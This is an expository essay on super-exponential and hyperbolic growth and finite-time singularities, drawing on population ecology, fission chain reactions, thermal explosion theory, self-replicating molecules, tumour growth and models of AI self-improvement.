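# Super-exponential growth: why it is rare, and whether anything could grow to infinity in finite time

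## Exponential growth, faster growth, and growth that reaches infinity

Super-exponential growth is growth faster than exponential. A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every unit of time, as a debt does at a fixed rate of compound interest. Its growth rate (its change per unit of time divided by its size) and its doubling time stay constant. In super-exponential growth, the growth rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

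Suppose two quantities both start at 1. The first grows at a constant 10% a year, compounded continuously, and doubles every 6.9 years. The second has a growth rate proportional to its size, so it grows at 10% a year at size 1, 20% at size 2, and 40% at size 4. It doubles in 5 years, then in 2.5, then in 1.25. The doubling times 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … add up to 10, so by year 10 the second quantity has doubled infinitely many times and passed every finite value, while the first has reached 2.7.

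A finite-time singularity is a date by which a quantity in a model passes every finite value. Equations with such singularities appear in work on world population, share prices, fluids, and AI systems that help to design their successors. Few of the people who use these equations expect the real quantity to become infinite. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) fitted such equations to one to two thousand years of population figures. They regard singularities as idealisations that never occur in reality but foreshadow a change of regime. A literal singularity would require a quantity in the world, not just in a model, to pass every finite value by a finite date.

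### Why exponential growth is the usual case

Things that copy themselves grow exponentially as long as the copies do not affect one another. If each animal in a closed population of N has on average b young a year and a yearly risk d of dying, the population gains bN animals and loses dN a year, so it changes by (b − d)N. Doubling the number of animals doubles both births and deaths, so the growth rate, b − d, stays the same.

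In *Does population ecology have general laws?*, Turchin (2001) compares this result to the law of inertia. A body keeps its speed when no force acts on it, and a population keeps its growth rate when nothing in its surroundings changes systematically. The result still holds under most complications. A population with age groups settles into a stable mix of ages and then grows exponentially. If births and deaths are random, the expected size still grows exponentially, and so does the total when the animals spread outward from a centre. The law could have been false. In the Middle Ages people thought that dirty laundry bred mice. If they had been right, the supply of new mice would have depended on the laundry rather than the number of mice, and a small population would have grown linearly.

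Exponential growth can surprise economists because in their models the speed of growth is often proportional to size raised to some power, and growth is exponential only if that power is exactly one. Ord (2026) reports in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of AI systems that improve AI, that economists call this a "knife-edge" case. When things copy themselves independently, a power of exactly one is no coincidence, because twice as many copiers make twice as many copies.

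Growth faster than exponential requires members to raise one another's growth rate. When members compete, the growth rate falls as numbers rise. In the simplest case it falls linearly, and the population follows the S-shaped logistic curve, levelling off at a fixed size. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes follow this curve reasonably well. In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) described how members that can communicate might instead form coalitions against the hazards of nature, so that a larger population could have a higher growth rate. They made the growth rate proportional to a power of the population and used this form to predict an infinite world population in November 2026.

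Mutual help of this kind certainly exists among animals and plants. Ecologists call it the Allee effect, after the zoologist W. C. Allee. Sparse cordgrass at the edge of an invasion runs short of pollen, and foxes on the Californian Channel Islands survive better when more of them share the risk from predators. But the help rarely outweighs the crowding. *Limited evidence for the demographic Allee effect from numerous species across taxa* (Gregory, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2010) compared five models of the population counts for each of 1,198 species: no growth, exponential growth with and without an Allee effect, and logistic growth with and without one. The logistic model without an Allee effect came out best most often. Models with an Allee effect came out best for 13 species, or 1.1%.

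That figure probably understates the effect somewhat. The main comparison covered only strong Allee effects, in which a population below some threshold shrinks, and counting errors can make a growth rate appear to fall as numbers rise. When Gregory and colleagues divided the statistical support among all five models instead of picking the best model for each species, the Allee models received 12%, still a small minority. *Insect population dynamics under Wolbachia-induced cytoplasmic incompatibility* reports a laboratory test that did include very small populations, and it found that greater numbers did not help growth. Populations of the fruit fly *Drosophila suzukii* started from between 1 and 100 pairs and grew exponentially for eight weeks. The growth rate was highest in populations that started from a single pair, and about a fifth lower in those that started from 100.

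Even where an Allee effect operates, crowding eventually outweighs it. *Demographic and Component Allee Effects in Southern Lake Superior Gray Wolves* describes a hump-shaped relation in which the growth rate rises with density while animals are scarce and falls after that. The rise can continue only if resources keep up, which they can't for a population in a bottle. In the physical model of *Modes of Growth in Dynamic Systems* (2012), a system feeds on a reservoir, and its growth rate can keep rising only if the reservoir draws on an outside source and grows at least two-thirds as fast as the system.

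### The blow-up condition

A rising growth rate does not by itself carry a quantity to infinity. Whether it does depends on how steeply the speed of growth rises with size. Let A be the size, and suppose that the speed depends on nothing else:

dA/dt = f(A)

If f(A) = 0.1A, A grows at a constant 10%. If f(A) = 0.1A², A is the accelerating quantity that reaches infinity in year 10.

Ord finds the date of the infinity, if there is one, by adding up the time that each bit of growth takes. At size A the quantity climbs at speed f(A). A small climb of dA therefore takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a stretch of road takes its length divided by the speed of the car. The time for the whole climb, from the starting size A₀ to infinity, is the sum of all these small times:

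T = ∫ dA / f(A), from A = A₀ to A = ∞

The quantity must pass through infinitely many steps to reach infinity, but each step takes less time as the speed rises, and the total time may be finite. If it is, there is a singularity at time T. If the total is infinite, the quantity may still grow without limit, but it is finite at every date. The blow-up condition, which mathematicians call Osgood's test, is that the integral giving the total time is finite.

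This holds only if the speed f(A) stays above zero at every size from A₀ upward, because a quantity whose speed falls to zero at some size never grows past it, as with the logistic curve. The equation also assumes that growth feeds back on itself instantly. A real feedback loop takes time to complete, called its generation time, and this delay matters a great deal for machines that speed up their own design.

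The table applies the test to five speeds. The logarithms are natural, and every quantity starts at e, about 2.718, where the logarithm equals 1. At size 1 the logarithm is zero, so a quantity with speed A log A would never grow. The unit of time is arbitrary.

| Speed f(A) | Time to reach 10¹⁰⁰ | Time to reach infinity | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 229 | never | exponential |
| A log A | 5.4 | never | double-exponential |
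| A (log A)² | 0.996 | 1 | singular, but not hyperbolic |
| A^1.01 | 89 | 99 | hyperbolic |
| A² | 0.37 | 0.37 | hyperbolic |

For f(A) = A, the time to reach size A grows as log A. Every doubling takes 0.69 units of time, so A never reaches infinity in finite time.

For f(A) = A log A, the time to reach A grows as log(log A). This function grows extremely slowly, but it eventually passes every finite value, so the integral is infinite and there is no singularity. If the time elapsed is t = log(log A), then log A = e^t and A = e^(e^t). The logarithm of A grows exponentially, which is the definition of double-exponential growth.

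Squaring the logarithm makes the quantity reach infinity in finite time. With f(A) = A(log A)², the remaining time at size A is 1/log A, so a quantity that starts at log A = 1 reaches infinity after exactly one unit of time.

The last two rows are cases of hyperbolic growth, in which the speed is proportional to a power of size greater than one. Grosjean and Huillet (2016), in *Deterministic versus stochastic aspects of superexponential population growth models*, show that if the speed is f(A) = kA^p, with p above one, a quantity that starts at size A₀ reaches infinity at time A₀^(1−p) / (k(p − 1)). With k = 0.1, p = 2 and a starting size of 1, that is year 10. Bringing p closer to one delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it as long as p stays above one. Starting from size 1 with k = 1, the singularity comes after 100 units of time if p is 1.01 and after 1,000 if p is 1.001. Johansen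 and Sornette make the same point in terms of the growth rate, which leads to a singularity if it rises with any positive power of size, however small.

A logarithm rises more slowly than any positive power, which leaves a gap between exponential growth and growth with a singularity. Ord shows that a series of equations falls in this gap. Multiplying A log A by log(log A) makes the growth triple-exponential, still with no singularity, and multiplying again by log(log(log A)) makes it quadruple-exponential. Raising the last factor in any of these products to a power even slightly above one makes the quantity reach infinity in finite time.

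Nothing real can fall in this narrow gap if the speed of growth must be a power of size, but Ord gives a reason to think that the speed could take another form. In his example, A is the number of researchers working to increase A, and each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to log A because they help one another. The field then grows at a speed proportional to A log A. He adds that the gap is still narrow, since ideas that get harder to find, or researchers who duplicate each other's work, could easily push the growth out of it.

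A quantity that reaches infinity in finite time can also grow more slowly, at ordinary sizes, than one that never does. In the table, the quantity with speed A^1.01 reaches infinity in finite time, but it takes 89 units of time to pass 10¹⁰⁰. The quantity with speed A log A passes 10¹⁰⁰ after 5.4 units, though it never reaches infinity. Except at the very start, A log A is the greater speed until A reaches about 10²⁸¹.

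### Two uses of "super-exponential"

Writers use the word in two ways. For Johansen and Sornette it describes a curve that bends upward on a chart with a logarithmic vertical scale, on which exponential growth would be a straight line. The growth rate has risen over the period on the chart. For Ord it describes growth that in the long run overtakes every exponential, which requires f(A)/A to rise past every limit as A grows. (Grosjean and Huillet have other names again: "superexponential" for double-exponential growth and "hyperexponential" for growth that reaches infinity.)

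A quantity can be super-exponential by the logarithmic-chart test but not in the long run. One model that Gregory and colleagues fitted has an Allee effect and no crowding. Its growth rate is r(1 − M/N), where N is the population and M is the threshold below which the population shrinks. The growth rate is almost zero just above the threshold and keeps rising as the population grows, so the curve always bends upward on a logarithmic chart. But the growth rate stays below r. In continuous time, the surplus N − M grows exponentially at rate r, so any exponential with a higher rate eventually overtakes the population.

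Growth can overtake every exponential without reaching infinity. Ord imagines some measure of AI capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30%, and so on. As a smooth curve, the growth rate after t months is 0.1t and the size is e^(0.05t²). The size is multiplied by about 1,300 after one year and about 3 trillion after two, but it is finite after any number of months. The doubling times shrink, from 3.7 months for the first to less than six days for the hundredth, but too slowly for their sum to be finite, unlike 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. The speed of growth at size A is A times the square root of 0.2 log A, which for large A is less than even A log A.

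A quantity reaches infinity in finite time if its growth rate keeps rising linearly with its size, but not if the rate rises linearly with time. The two patterns are easy to confuse over a few observations because time and size are both increasing.

### Why a finite stretch of data leaves the question open

The blow-up condition depends on how fast a quantity grows at every size from the start to infinity, but data always stop at some finite size. Suppose a quantity A is observed climbing from 1 to 1,000 in 9.99 years, and its speed is exactly 0.1A² per year the whole way. These observations fit at least three different futures. If the same rule holds beyond 1,000, A reaches infinity in less than four more days. If the growth rate instead stays at the 10,000% a year it has just reached, growth becomes exponential and there is no singularity. If the speed drops to zero at 2,000, A stops there.

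Slow growth over the observed range also does not exclude a singularity, because the speed may rise steeply at sizes that nobody has yet seen. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of f, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out a coming singularity. He would still count a speed that more than doubles when size doubles as some evidence for one. That seems right, provided that knowledge of the mechanism gives a reason to expect it to keep operating, because the curve alone does not give one.

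A coming slowdown can be just as hard to see. In logistic growth the growth rate is k(1 − y/L), where y is the size and L the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling it is still 99% of k, so the curve is almost a pure exponential, as *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) explains. Early observations therefore give a fairly good estimate of k but very little information about L. For example, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, interprets its results since 2019 as exponential growth. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the same results and found that the curve's steepest point had already passed. They offered this to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not as a rigorous forecast of their own. An S-curve fitted to a short record is at least as fragile.

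Even if a quantity is growing hyperbolically, the date at which it would reach infinity is hard to estimate. Johansen and Sornette report that when they let a computer choose the date freely, along with the equation's other constants, many different solutions fitted their short, noisy series almost equally well, with errors that differed by a few percent at most. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) adds that the fitted year can shift substantially with the choice of the last observation. It also cites an earlier fit that put a singularity in world output per head in 2005, and treats the closeness of that date to the 2008 financial crisis as a coincidence.

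The Economist illustrated this in March 2006 by extrapolating the number of blades on a razor from five data points; Improbable Research's *Infinitesimal razor blades* (2006) quotes the passage. If the points lay on a power law, the 14-bladed razor would arrive in 2100. But because several new razors had appeared recently, the points might instead lie on a hyperbola, in which case the number of blades would become infinite on a specific date.

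### Infinities that do no harm

Some quantities can become infinite without anything strange happening. If A starts at 1 and grows at a speed of 0.1A² a year, its reciprocal, 1/A, falls by exactly 0.1 a year, from 1 to 0.9 to 0.8, and reaches zero in year 10. That is the same event as A becoming infinite. More generally, if a positive quantity falls to zero at a finite date, steadily or not, its reciprocal becomes infinite on that date.

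A quantity A can therefore reach infinity only if its reciprocal, 1/A, can reach zero. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a machine runs before it fails. If a machine's makers reduce its failure rate from once a year to 0.9 times a year, then 0.8, and eventually zero, its mean time between failures becomes infinite. Such perfect reliability may be hard to achieve in practice, but it involves no paradox. If A is instead the number of people, 1/A is proportional to the land available per person, which could reach zero only if infinitely many people stood on a finite planet.

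Similarly, in simple models of a checkout queue with random arrivals, the average wait grows roughly as the reciprocal of the spare capacity. If the shop gets steadily busier until customers bring exactly as much work as the till can handle, the average wait in the model becomes infinite. This is a long-run average for a queue that would keep lengthening if the load never eased, so each customer that day still waits a finite time.

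Physicists call an infinity that comes from the choice of measure a coordinate singularity. The equations that Karl Schwarzschild published for a black hole in 1916 had one at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns. Physicists took decades to establish that a change of coordinates removes it. The singularity at the black hole's centre remains in any coordinates.

Whether growth counts as exponential, or faster, depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess, where players' Elo ratings are essentially the logarithm of a measure of strength based on the odds of winning. Computer programs whose ratings have risen in a straight line have therefore improved exponentially when measured by the odds. Changing the scale usually doesn't affect whether there is a singularity. Taking logarithms, for example, doesn't remove one, because if a quantity passes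 every finite value by some date, its logarithm does too.

A quantity's growth rate can also become infinite while its size stays finite. Johansen and Sornette give the equation dp/dt = p²/(1 − tp), whose solution starts at 1 and rises ever more steeply. The growth rate becomes infinite at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, when p is only about 2.718.

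## Nuclear and thermal explosions

The number of neutrons in an exploding fission bomb grows only exponentially, although the bomb is often used to illustrate runaway growth. In the usual equation for a gas that heats itself in a warm vessel, the temperature can explode faster, reaching infinity in finite time.

### Fission chain reactions

When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it can split in two, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons, which can split further nuclei. Glasstone and Dolan (1977), in *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a handbook from the US Departments of Defense and Energy, treat this process as a series of generations. According to their first chapter, *General Principles of Nuclear Explosions*, an average fission releases about 2.5 neutrons, of which roughly 0.5 escape or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split. The other two cause new fissions, so the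 number of neutrons doubles each generation. The generation time, from a neutron's release to its capture by another nucleus, is about 10⁻⁸ seconds.

If x is the net gain in neutrons per fission, here about 1, and g is the generation time, then a population of N neutrons grows at the speed

dN/dt = (x/g)N

The growth rate is x/g, and neither x nor g depends on N. A neutron's chance of splitting a nucleus depends on the metal around it, not on how many other neutrons there are. The number of neutrons therefore grows exponentially, for the same reason an uncrowded animal population does.

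Starting from one neutron, the chain reaction needs about 51 generations to release as much energy as 100 tons of TNT, and about 58 to release as much as 100,000 tons. The last seven generations, which take 0.07 microseconds, therefore release 99.9% of the energy of the larger explosion. This does not require growth faster than exponential, because the last seven multiplications by e (about 2.7) account for 99.9% of the total in any exponential.

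These counts come from the smooth equation, in which the population grows by a factor of e in each generation. If it doubles instead, the larger explosion takes about 84 generations. *Explosive chain reaction*, a page by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, describes a similar case, in which 80 doublings in a millionth of a second split a kilogram of material and release the energy of 18,000 tons of TNT.

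The growth rate changes only if x or g changes. Neutrons escape through the surface of the metal, while fission produces them throughout its volume, so a larger or denser piece loses a smaller share. The critical mass is the amount at which the chain reaction just sustains itself. Some bombs use conventional explosives to compress uranium or plutonium past this point. This raises x, but the neutrons don't cause the compression. Reactor operators keep x close to zero. In an example in Nave's *Control Rods for Fission Reactors*, each generation is 1.001 times as large as the last, so the reaction takes 693 generations to double.

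Physicists did not have enough enriched material to test a chain reaction sustained by prompt neutrons alone (those that emerge within 10⁻¹² seconds of fission) until early 1945. *Critical Assemblies* (2021) describes the experiments at Los Alamos and gives the same exponential law for such a reaction.

The bomb's own heat ends the growth. After about 50 generations, or half a microsecond, the metal is so hot that it begins to expand rapidly. Neutrons then escape more easily, x falls below zero, and the chain dies out. A heavy casing called a tamper delays the expansion by its inertia, but much of the fuel still does not split. A 20-kiloton bomb splits about 2.5 pounds of its uranium or plutonium.

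The word "explosion", which I. J. Good later used in the phrase "intelligence explosion", therefore does not imply growth faster than exponential. Such growth requires the product of a reaction to speed the reaction up, as heat does in many chemical reactions.

### Heat gain against heat loss

Molecules react only if their energy is at least E, the reaction's activation energy. The Arrhenius law gives the fraction of molecules with this much energy as e^(−E/RT), where T is the absolute temperature and R is the gas constant. If the reaction gives off heat, the heat raises T, which speeds up the reaction, which gives off more heat.

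The Dutch chemist van 't Hoff explained ignition along these lines in 1884, but without a quantitative theory. In *Thermal Theory of Combustion and Explosion*, Semenov (1942) recounts developing one in 1927–28, after working on electrical insulators. A current warms an insulator, the heat makes it conduct better, and at a high enough voltage the insulator melts through.

Semenov considered a gas in a vessel whose walls stay at a temperature T₀. The gas produces heat in proportion to e^(−E/RT), a curve that bends upward as the gas gets hotter. It loses heat in proportion to T − T₀, a straight line. If the line crosses the curve, the gas warms up to the first crossing and stays there, because just above that temperature it loses more heat than it produces. If the curve lies above the line at every temperature, the gas keeps getting hotter until it explodes.

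At the threshold between the two outcomes, the line just touches the curve. Semenov showed that the gas is then only about RT₀²/E hotter than the walls. For walls at 700 kelvin and an activation energy of 60,000 calories per mole, the difference is 16 degrees.

This small temperature step is a convenient unit. Let θ be the number of such steps by which the gas is hotter than the walls. As long as θ is small, each step multiplies the speed of the reaction by about e. With a suitable unit of time, the equation becomes

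dθ/dt = e^θ − cθ

where c is the strength of the cooling. The gas can settle only where e^θ = cθ, which has a solution only if c is at least e, or about 2.718. With c = 3, the gas settles at θ = 0.62, which in Semenov's example is 10 degrees above the walls. With c = 2.7 it explodes. More detailed calculations also give a sharp threshold. Semenov cites numerical solutions by Todes and Melentyev in which a change of 0.2% in the pressure near the threshold is enough to change the character of a typical explosive reaction.

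His theory assumes that the gas is well mixed and has the same temperature everywhere. As *Thermo-kinetic explosions* (2020) explains, his student David Frank-Kamenetskii covered the opposite case, in which heat escapes only by conduction. The middle is then the hottest part. For a slab with both faces held at the outside temperature, a steady state must satisfy

d²θ/dx² = −δe^θ

where x is now the position across the slab and δ compares the production of heat with its conduction to the surface. A steady state exists only if δ is no more than 0.88 for a slab, 2.00 for a long cylinder, or 3.32 for a sphere. In most real systems heat leaves by both conduction and convection, so the true threshold lies outside either theory.

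Because δ is proportional to the square of the thickness, size alone can cause ignition. A slab with δ = 0.5 is safe, but a slab of the same material 1.4 times as thick has δ = 0.98 and ignites. Buckmaster and Ludford (1980), in *Mathematical Theory of Laminar Combustion XII*, mention Joseph Conrad's story "Youth", in which a ship's cargo of damp coal catches fire on the way to Bangkok. They warn that the theory does not suit natural materials such as wood chips, whose activation energy is too low for its approximations. The theory works better for gases. The computed and measured ignition temperatures that Semenov lists for three gases agree well.

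### The equation that reaches infinity

Far above the threshold, the reaction produces heat so much faster than the walls remove it that the cooling term hardly matters. Dropping it leaves

dθ/dt = e^θ

If θ starts at 0, the solution is θ = −ln(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. The blow-up condition gives the same time, since the integral of e^(−θ) from zero to infinity is 1.

The speed of the reaction, w = e^θ, grows hyperbolically, since dw/dt = w². The temperature rises much more slowly, as the logarithm of the speed. With one hundredth of the time left, θ is 4.6, and with one millionth left it is only 13.8. In Semenov's example, these values correspond to about 75 and 225 degrees above the temperature of the walls.

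In a slab above Frank-Kamenetskii's threshold, the equation's solution θ becomes infinite at the centre while staying finite everywhere else. *Lectures on Mathematical Combustion* (Buckmaster and Ludford, 1983) describes a central hot spot that narrows as it heats up, its width shrinking roughly as the square root of the time remaining before θ becomes infinite. In a real slab, the hot spot turns into a flame that travels outward and burns the rest.

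### Why no real temperature becomes infinite

The simplified equation ignores the fact that a reaction uses up its fuel, so it can release only a limited amount of heat. Its e^θ term also approximates the Arrhenius law only near the starting temperature. The true factor, e^(−E/RT), is a fraction of the molecules, so it can never exceed one. As the temperature increases, it rises steeply at first, then levels off.

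Either fact alone removes the infinity, as an example from *Analytical solutions of the Arrhenius-Semenov problem for constant volume burn* (Craven, 2023) shows. A sealed and perfectly insulated vessel starts at 800 kelvin. Burning all the fuel would heat it to 4,000 kelvin, and E/R, the activation energy expressed as a temperature, is 6,000 kelvin. One unit of θ is therefore 107 degrees. The table gives the solutions with and without each correction. In the solutions where the fuel runs out, the reaction rate is proportional to the amount of fuel left. Time is in the units of the simplified equation.

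| Reaction speed | Fuel | Time to reach 2,400 K | Temperature at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| simplified, e^θ | unlimited | 1.00 | none: infinite at t = 1 |
| simplified, e^θ | runs out | 1.04 | 4,000 K |
| full Arrhenius law | unlimited | 1.43 | about 78,000 K |
| full Arrhenius law | runs out | 1.57 | just under 4,000 K |

If the fuel is limited, the temperature cannot pass 4,000 kelvin, however fast the reaction goes. With unlimited fuel, the Arrhenius law lets the temperature rise without limit, but it stays finite at every moment. At 4,000 kelvin, the reaction is about 10 trillion times as fast as at the start under the simplified equation, but only about 400 times as fast under the Arrhenius law. Under that law, it can never be more than about 1,800 times as fast, whatever the temperature. Once the speed levels off, each further degree takes about as long as the one before, so the blow-up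 condition fails. The temperature then rises linearly, by about 193,000 degrees per unit of time, which is unrealistic for a vessel of gas.

Buckmaster and Ludford attribute the infinity to ignoring fuel use. Fuel use explains why a real flame stops getting hotter, but ignoring it can't be the only cause of the infinity, because their exact solution with unlimited fuel and the full Arrhenius law stays finite at all times. The infinity returns when they simplify that solution for very large activation energies. In *Impulsive Spot Heating and Thermal Explosion of Interstellar Grains Revisited*, Ivlev, Röcker and colleagues (2015) used the full law and unlimited fuel in a model of dust grains in space, whose icy coatings can explode when a cosmic ray hits them. Above the threshold, the temperature in their model rises sharply, then settles into linear growth.

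Whether the Arrhenius curve begins to level off before the fuel runs out depends on the reaction. The curve bends upward only until the temperature reaches half of E/R. In Craven's example this is 3,000 kelvin, so the levelling off begins before the fuel is gone. For most of the reactions that interested Semenov, E was above 20,000 calories per mole, so the curve bends upward until 5,000 kelvin or higher. Explosions reach a few thousand degrees, so these reactions run out of fuel before the levelling off matters much.

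The date of the false infinity is still useful. In Craven's example it comes too early, at t = 1, whereas the full equation does not reach 2,400 kelvin until t = 1.57. The error shrinks as the activation energy rises. With an activation energy of 60,000 calories per mole and a starting temperature of 700 kelvin, the date is only about 5% too early if the loss of fuel is negligible. The date marks the change from slow warming to fast burning, which fits well with Johansen and Sornette's view that a singularity foreshadows a change of regime.

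It is hard to predict from the slow warming where the burning will stop. Semenov calculated that a typical explosive gas uses no more than about 1% of its fuel before its temperature rises sharply, so until then the fuel limit has almost no effect on the temperature curve.

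## Molecules, cells and tumours

Things that copy themselves can hinder one another, help one another or have no effect on one another. In the simplest equations, they grow more slowly than exponentially if they hinder one another, and their number reaches infinity in finite time if they help.

### Three growth laws for molecules

Many biologists think that before there were cells, strands of RNA or something similar copied themselves without enzymes. As *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* recounts, Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith described such molecules with a single equation,

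dx/dt = kx^p

where x is the concentration of the molecule, k is a constant, and p depends on how the copies affect one another. If they copy independently, p is 1.

If strands stick to their copies, p is 1/2. A strand is a template along which building blocks line up and join into a copy. The copy tends to stay attached, and a paired strand can't make further copies. In the model in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (Kovács, Barabás and colleagues, 2026), pairs separate at a rate proportional to the number of pairs, while single strands meet and pair up again at a rate proportional to the square of their number. Once most strands are paired, four times as many strands in total means only twice as many single ones, so growth speed is proportional to the square root of the total. The growth is called parabolic because x increases as the square of time. According to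 the paper, laboratory experiments with short strands of nucleic acid agree with this square-root law.

If molecules help one another copy, p can be 2. The best-known case is the hypercycle, which Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed in the 1970s. It is a ring of molecules in which each kind speeds up the copying of the next, and the last helps the first. The molecule being copied has to meet a helper, so doubling all the concentrations quadruples the number of meetings.

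| | Parabolic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Effect of copies on one another | hindrance | none | help |
| Growth rate when x quadruples | halves | stays the same | quadruples |
| x at time t, if x starts at 1 and k = 1 | (1 + t/2)² | e^t | 1/(1 − t), infinite at t = 1 |

Szathmáry and Maynard Smith were interested in how each law affects competition. Suppose two kinds of molecule share a pool that holds a fixed total, and any surplus is washed out without favouring either kind. The kind with the higher growth rate, kx^(p−1), increases its share. When p is 1, the growth rate is k, so the kind with the larger k always takes over, as in ordinary natural selection. When p is 1/2, a kind grows faster the rarer it is, so neither disappears. If one has twice the k of the other, they settle at a ratio of four to one. When p is 2, a kind grows faster the more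 common it is, so a newcomer with twice the k of the established kind still dies out unless it starts with more than a third of the total.

Kovács and colleagues show that slow kinds can die out under parabolic growth, even though it became known as "survival of everybody". A rare strand meets few partners to stick to, so its growth rate levels off at a finite value. The square-root law instead implies an infinite growth rate as x approaches zero, which would rescue any kind from extinction. In the simulations of *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, the vast majority of kinds did survive when the population was large and the copying rates differed little. A strand that doesn't pair up again after separating from its copy grows exponentially, and it absorbs any increase in the total concentration, even if it copies more slowly than its competitors.

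The hyperbolic law fails at high concentrations, where templates find helpers almost at once but copying still takes some time, τ. If the wait for a helper averages 1/(kx), the growth rate per template is about kx/(1 + kτx), which can never exceed 1/τ. Growth is therefore nearly hyperbolic at first and becomes nearly exponential. Hypercycles may never reach such concentrations. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* calls them the first attempt to explain how different early molecules could coexist, and lists several reasons why they may fail. For example, a molecule that others help to copy, but that doesn't help copy them, can spread at their expense.

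### Tumours that speed up

In most models, tumours grow no faster than exponentially. In a compact ball of cells, only those near the surface have room to divide, so the ball's volume increases at a rate proportional to the volume to the power 2/3. Kimmel, Marzban and colleagues (2026), in *Universal principles of cell population growth follow from local contact inhibition*, derived five classical growth laws, none faster than exponential, from one model of cells that stop dividing when neighbours crowd them.

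Pérez-García, Calvo and colleagues (2020), in *Universal scaling laws rule explosive growth in human cancers*, reported that many human cancers break this limit. They first used PET scans, which show how much of an injected tracer a tumour takes up, from six groups totalling 447 patients with cancers of the breast, head and neck, lung, rectum and brain. The tracer measured glucose uptake in four groups and reflected cell division in the other two. Tracer uptake rose with tumour volume to a power between 1.18 and 1.39, and the six values clustered around 5/4. If uptake measures the speed of growth, p is about 5/4.

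These scans were of different patients, each at a single time. They could give a power above one even if every tumour grew exponentially, provided that the fast-growing ones tended to be larger when doctors found them. Repeated scans of the same untreated tumour are better evidence, but they are rare because doctors usually treat cancers promptly. Pérez-García and colleagues found such scans for five patients with brain metastases (tumours that had spread there from elsewhere), five with lung cancer, six with gliomas (tumours of the brain's supporting cells), and six atypical cases from an older study of meningiomas (tumours of the brain's lining). The average p in these four groups ranged from 1.36 to 1.69. For six patients with a benign lung tumour, the best-fitting p was 0.5.

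When p is 5/4, each doubling takes 16% less time than the one before, and all the doublings together take 6.3 times as long as the first. A tumour of one cubic centimetre that first doubles in 100 days would reach one litre after about 520 days and become infinite after about 630. At one litre, its relative growth rate would be only 5.6 times its initial value. The acceleration is therefore mild over the sizes that doctors see, and with only a few scans it can easily be missed, or appear by chance. Pérez-García and colleagues give a formula for when the tumour would become infinite, but they point out that it runs short of space and nutrients first, and that the patient cannot survive its demands.

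A follow-up, *Growth exponents reflect evolutionary processes and treatment response in brain metastases* (Ocaña-Tienda, Pérez-Beteta and colleagues, 2023), also relied on small numbers. Of the 1,133 brain metastases in the records, ten were untreated and had three usable scans that showed growth each time. Their median p was 1.59, compared with about 0.64 for metastases growing during or after treatment. But the researchers fitted three constants to three volumes, so the curve had to fit almost perfectly whether or not the law was right. When they added random errors of up to 5% to the volumes, the average p shifted by less than 0.5 for 82% of the metastases in the whole study. A shift of 0.5, however, is the difference between exponential growth (p = 1) and a p of 1.5.

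Their mice provided more measurements, with a median p of 1.44 in 20 animals injected with human lung cancer cells. The researchers left out the scans from days 25 and 28, because by then the tumours nearly filled the brain and lack of space would have affected their growth.

### Faster cells or more blood

Pérez-García and colleagues attribute the acceleration to evolution inside the tumour. Mutations produce cells that multiply faster, and these gradually replace the others. Suppose 99% of the cells multiply at 1% a day and the rest at 2%. Each type grows exponentially, but the tumour's growth rate rises from 1.01% to 1.5% after about 460 days, when the two types are equally common, and then approaches 2%. In their simulations, tumours with one cell type grew more slowly than exponentially, while those with four types grew faster. They note that growth could stop accelerating once a mutation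 has spread through the tumour, unless new mutations keep appearing.

One of the co-authors, Youness Azimzade, soon published a different explanation. In *Super-Linear Growth Reveals the Allee Effect in Tumors*, Azimzade, Saberi and Gatenby (2021) argue that the mutations are too rare and too weak to explain the growth. By the estimate they use, a mutation that speeds up growth occurs about 3.4 times in 100,000 cell divisions and gives an advantage of 0.4%. If no cells died, the slower type would have to double about 1,650 times before such a mutant rose from 1% of the tumour to half, but about 40 doublings turn one cell into a kilogram of tumour. In their simulations, much larger mutation rates and advantages still did not raise p above one. When they started with 100 types of cell, p exceeded one only while the tumour was small, and only if the fastest type divided about seven times as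 fast as the slowest, whereas measured differences are 10–20%.

In their model, new blood vessels cause the acceleration. A tumour without its own vessels runs short of oxygen and stops growing at about two cubic millimetres. Cells short of oxygen release chemicals that make new vessels grow, the extra oxygen reactivates dormant cells, and p rises above one. Even then, the tumour grows more slowly than one of the same size could with enough oxygen. Once all of the tumour has enough oxygen, p falls to 2/3.

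The equations of Azimzade and colleagues leave out cell death, which weakens the case against evolution. If 100 cells die for every 101 that are born, raising births by 0.4% raises net growth by 40%. The simulations by Pérez-García and colleagues included cell death, and the more aggressive types died less often, which may explain part of the disagreement. The drop in p after treatment is also inconclusive. Ocaña-Tienda and colleagues explain it by treatment leaving fewer types of cell to compete, but radiation can also damage blood vessels. Both mechanisms can make a tumour accelerate for a while, but not indefinitely.

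### Help and crowding

The growth of new vessels is an Allee effect, like the shared pollen and shared risk described earlier, because each starved cell's signals bring oxygen to its neighbours. A simple equation shows why crowding usually reverses such an effect soon. Let C be the population as a fraction of its ceiling, and let its growth rate be

r(1 + hC)(1 − C)

where h is the strength of the help. The growth rate rises with C at first only if h is greater than one. It peaks at C = (h − 1)/(2h), which is less than half the ceiling however large h is. With h = 10, the growth rate triples by the time the population reaches 45% of its ceiling, then falls to zero. Azimzade and colleagues quote the case h = 1 as an example of the Allee effect, but there the crowding cancels the help from the start and the growth rate never rises.

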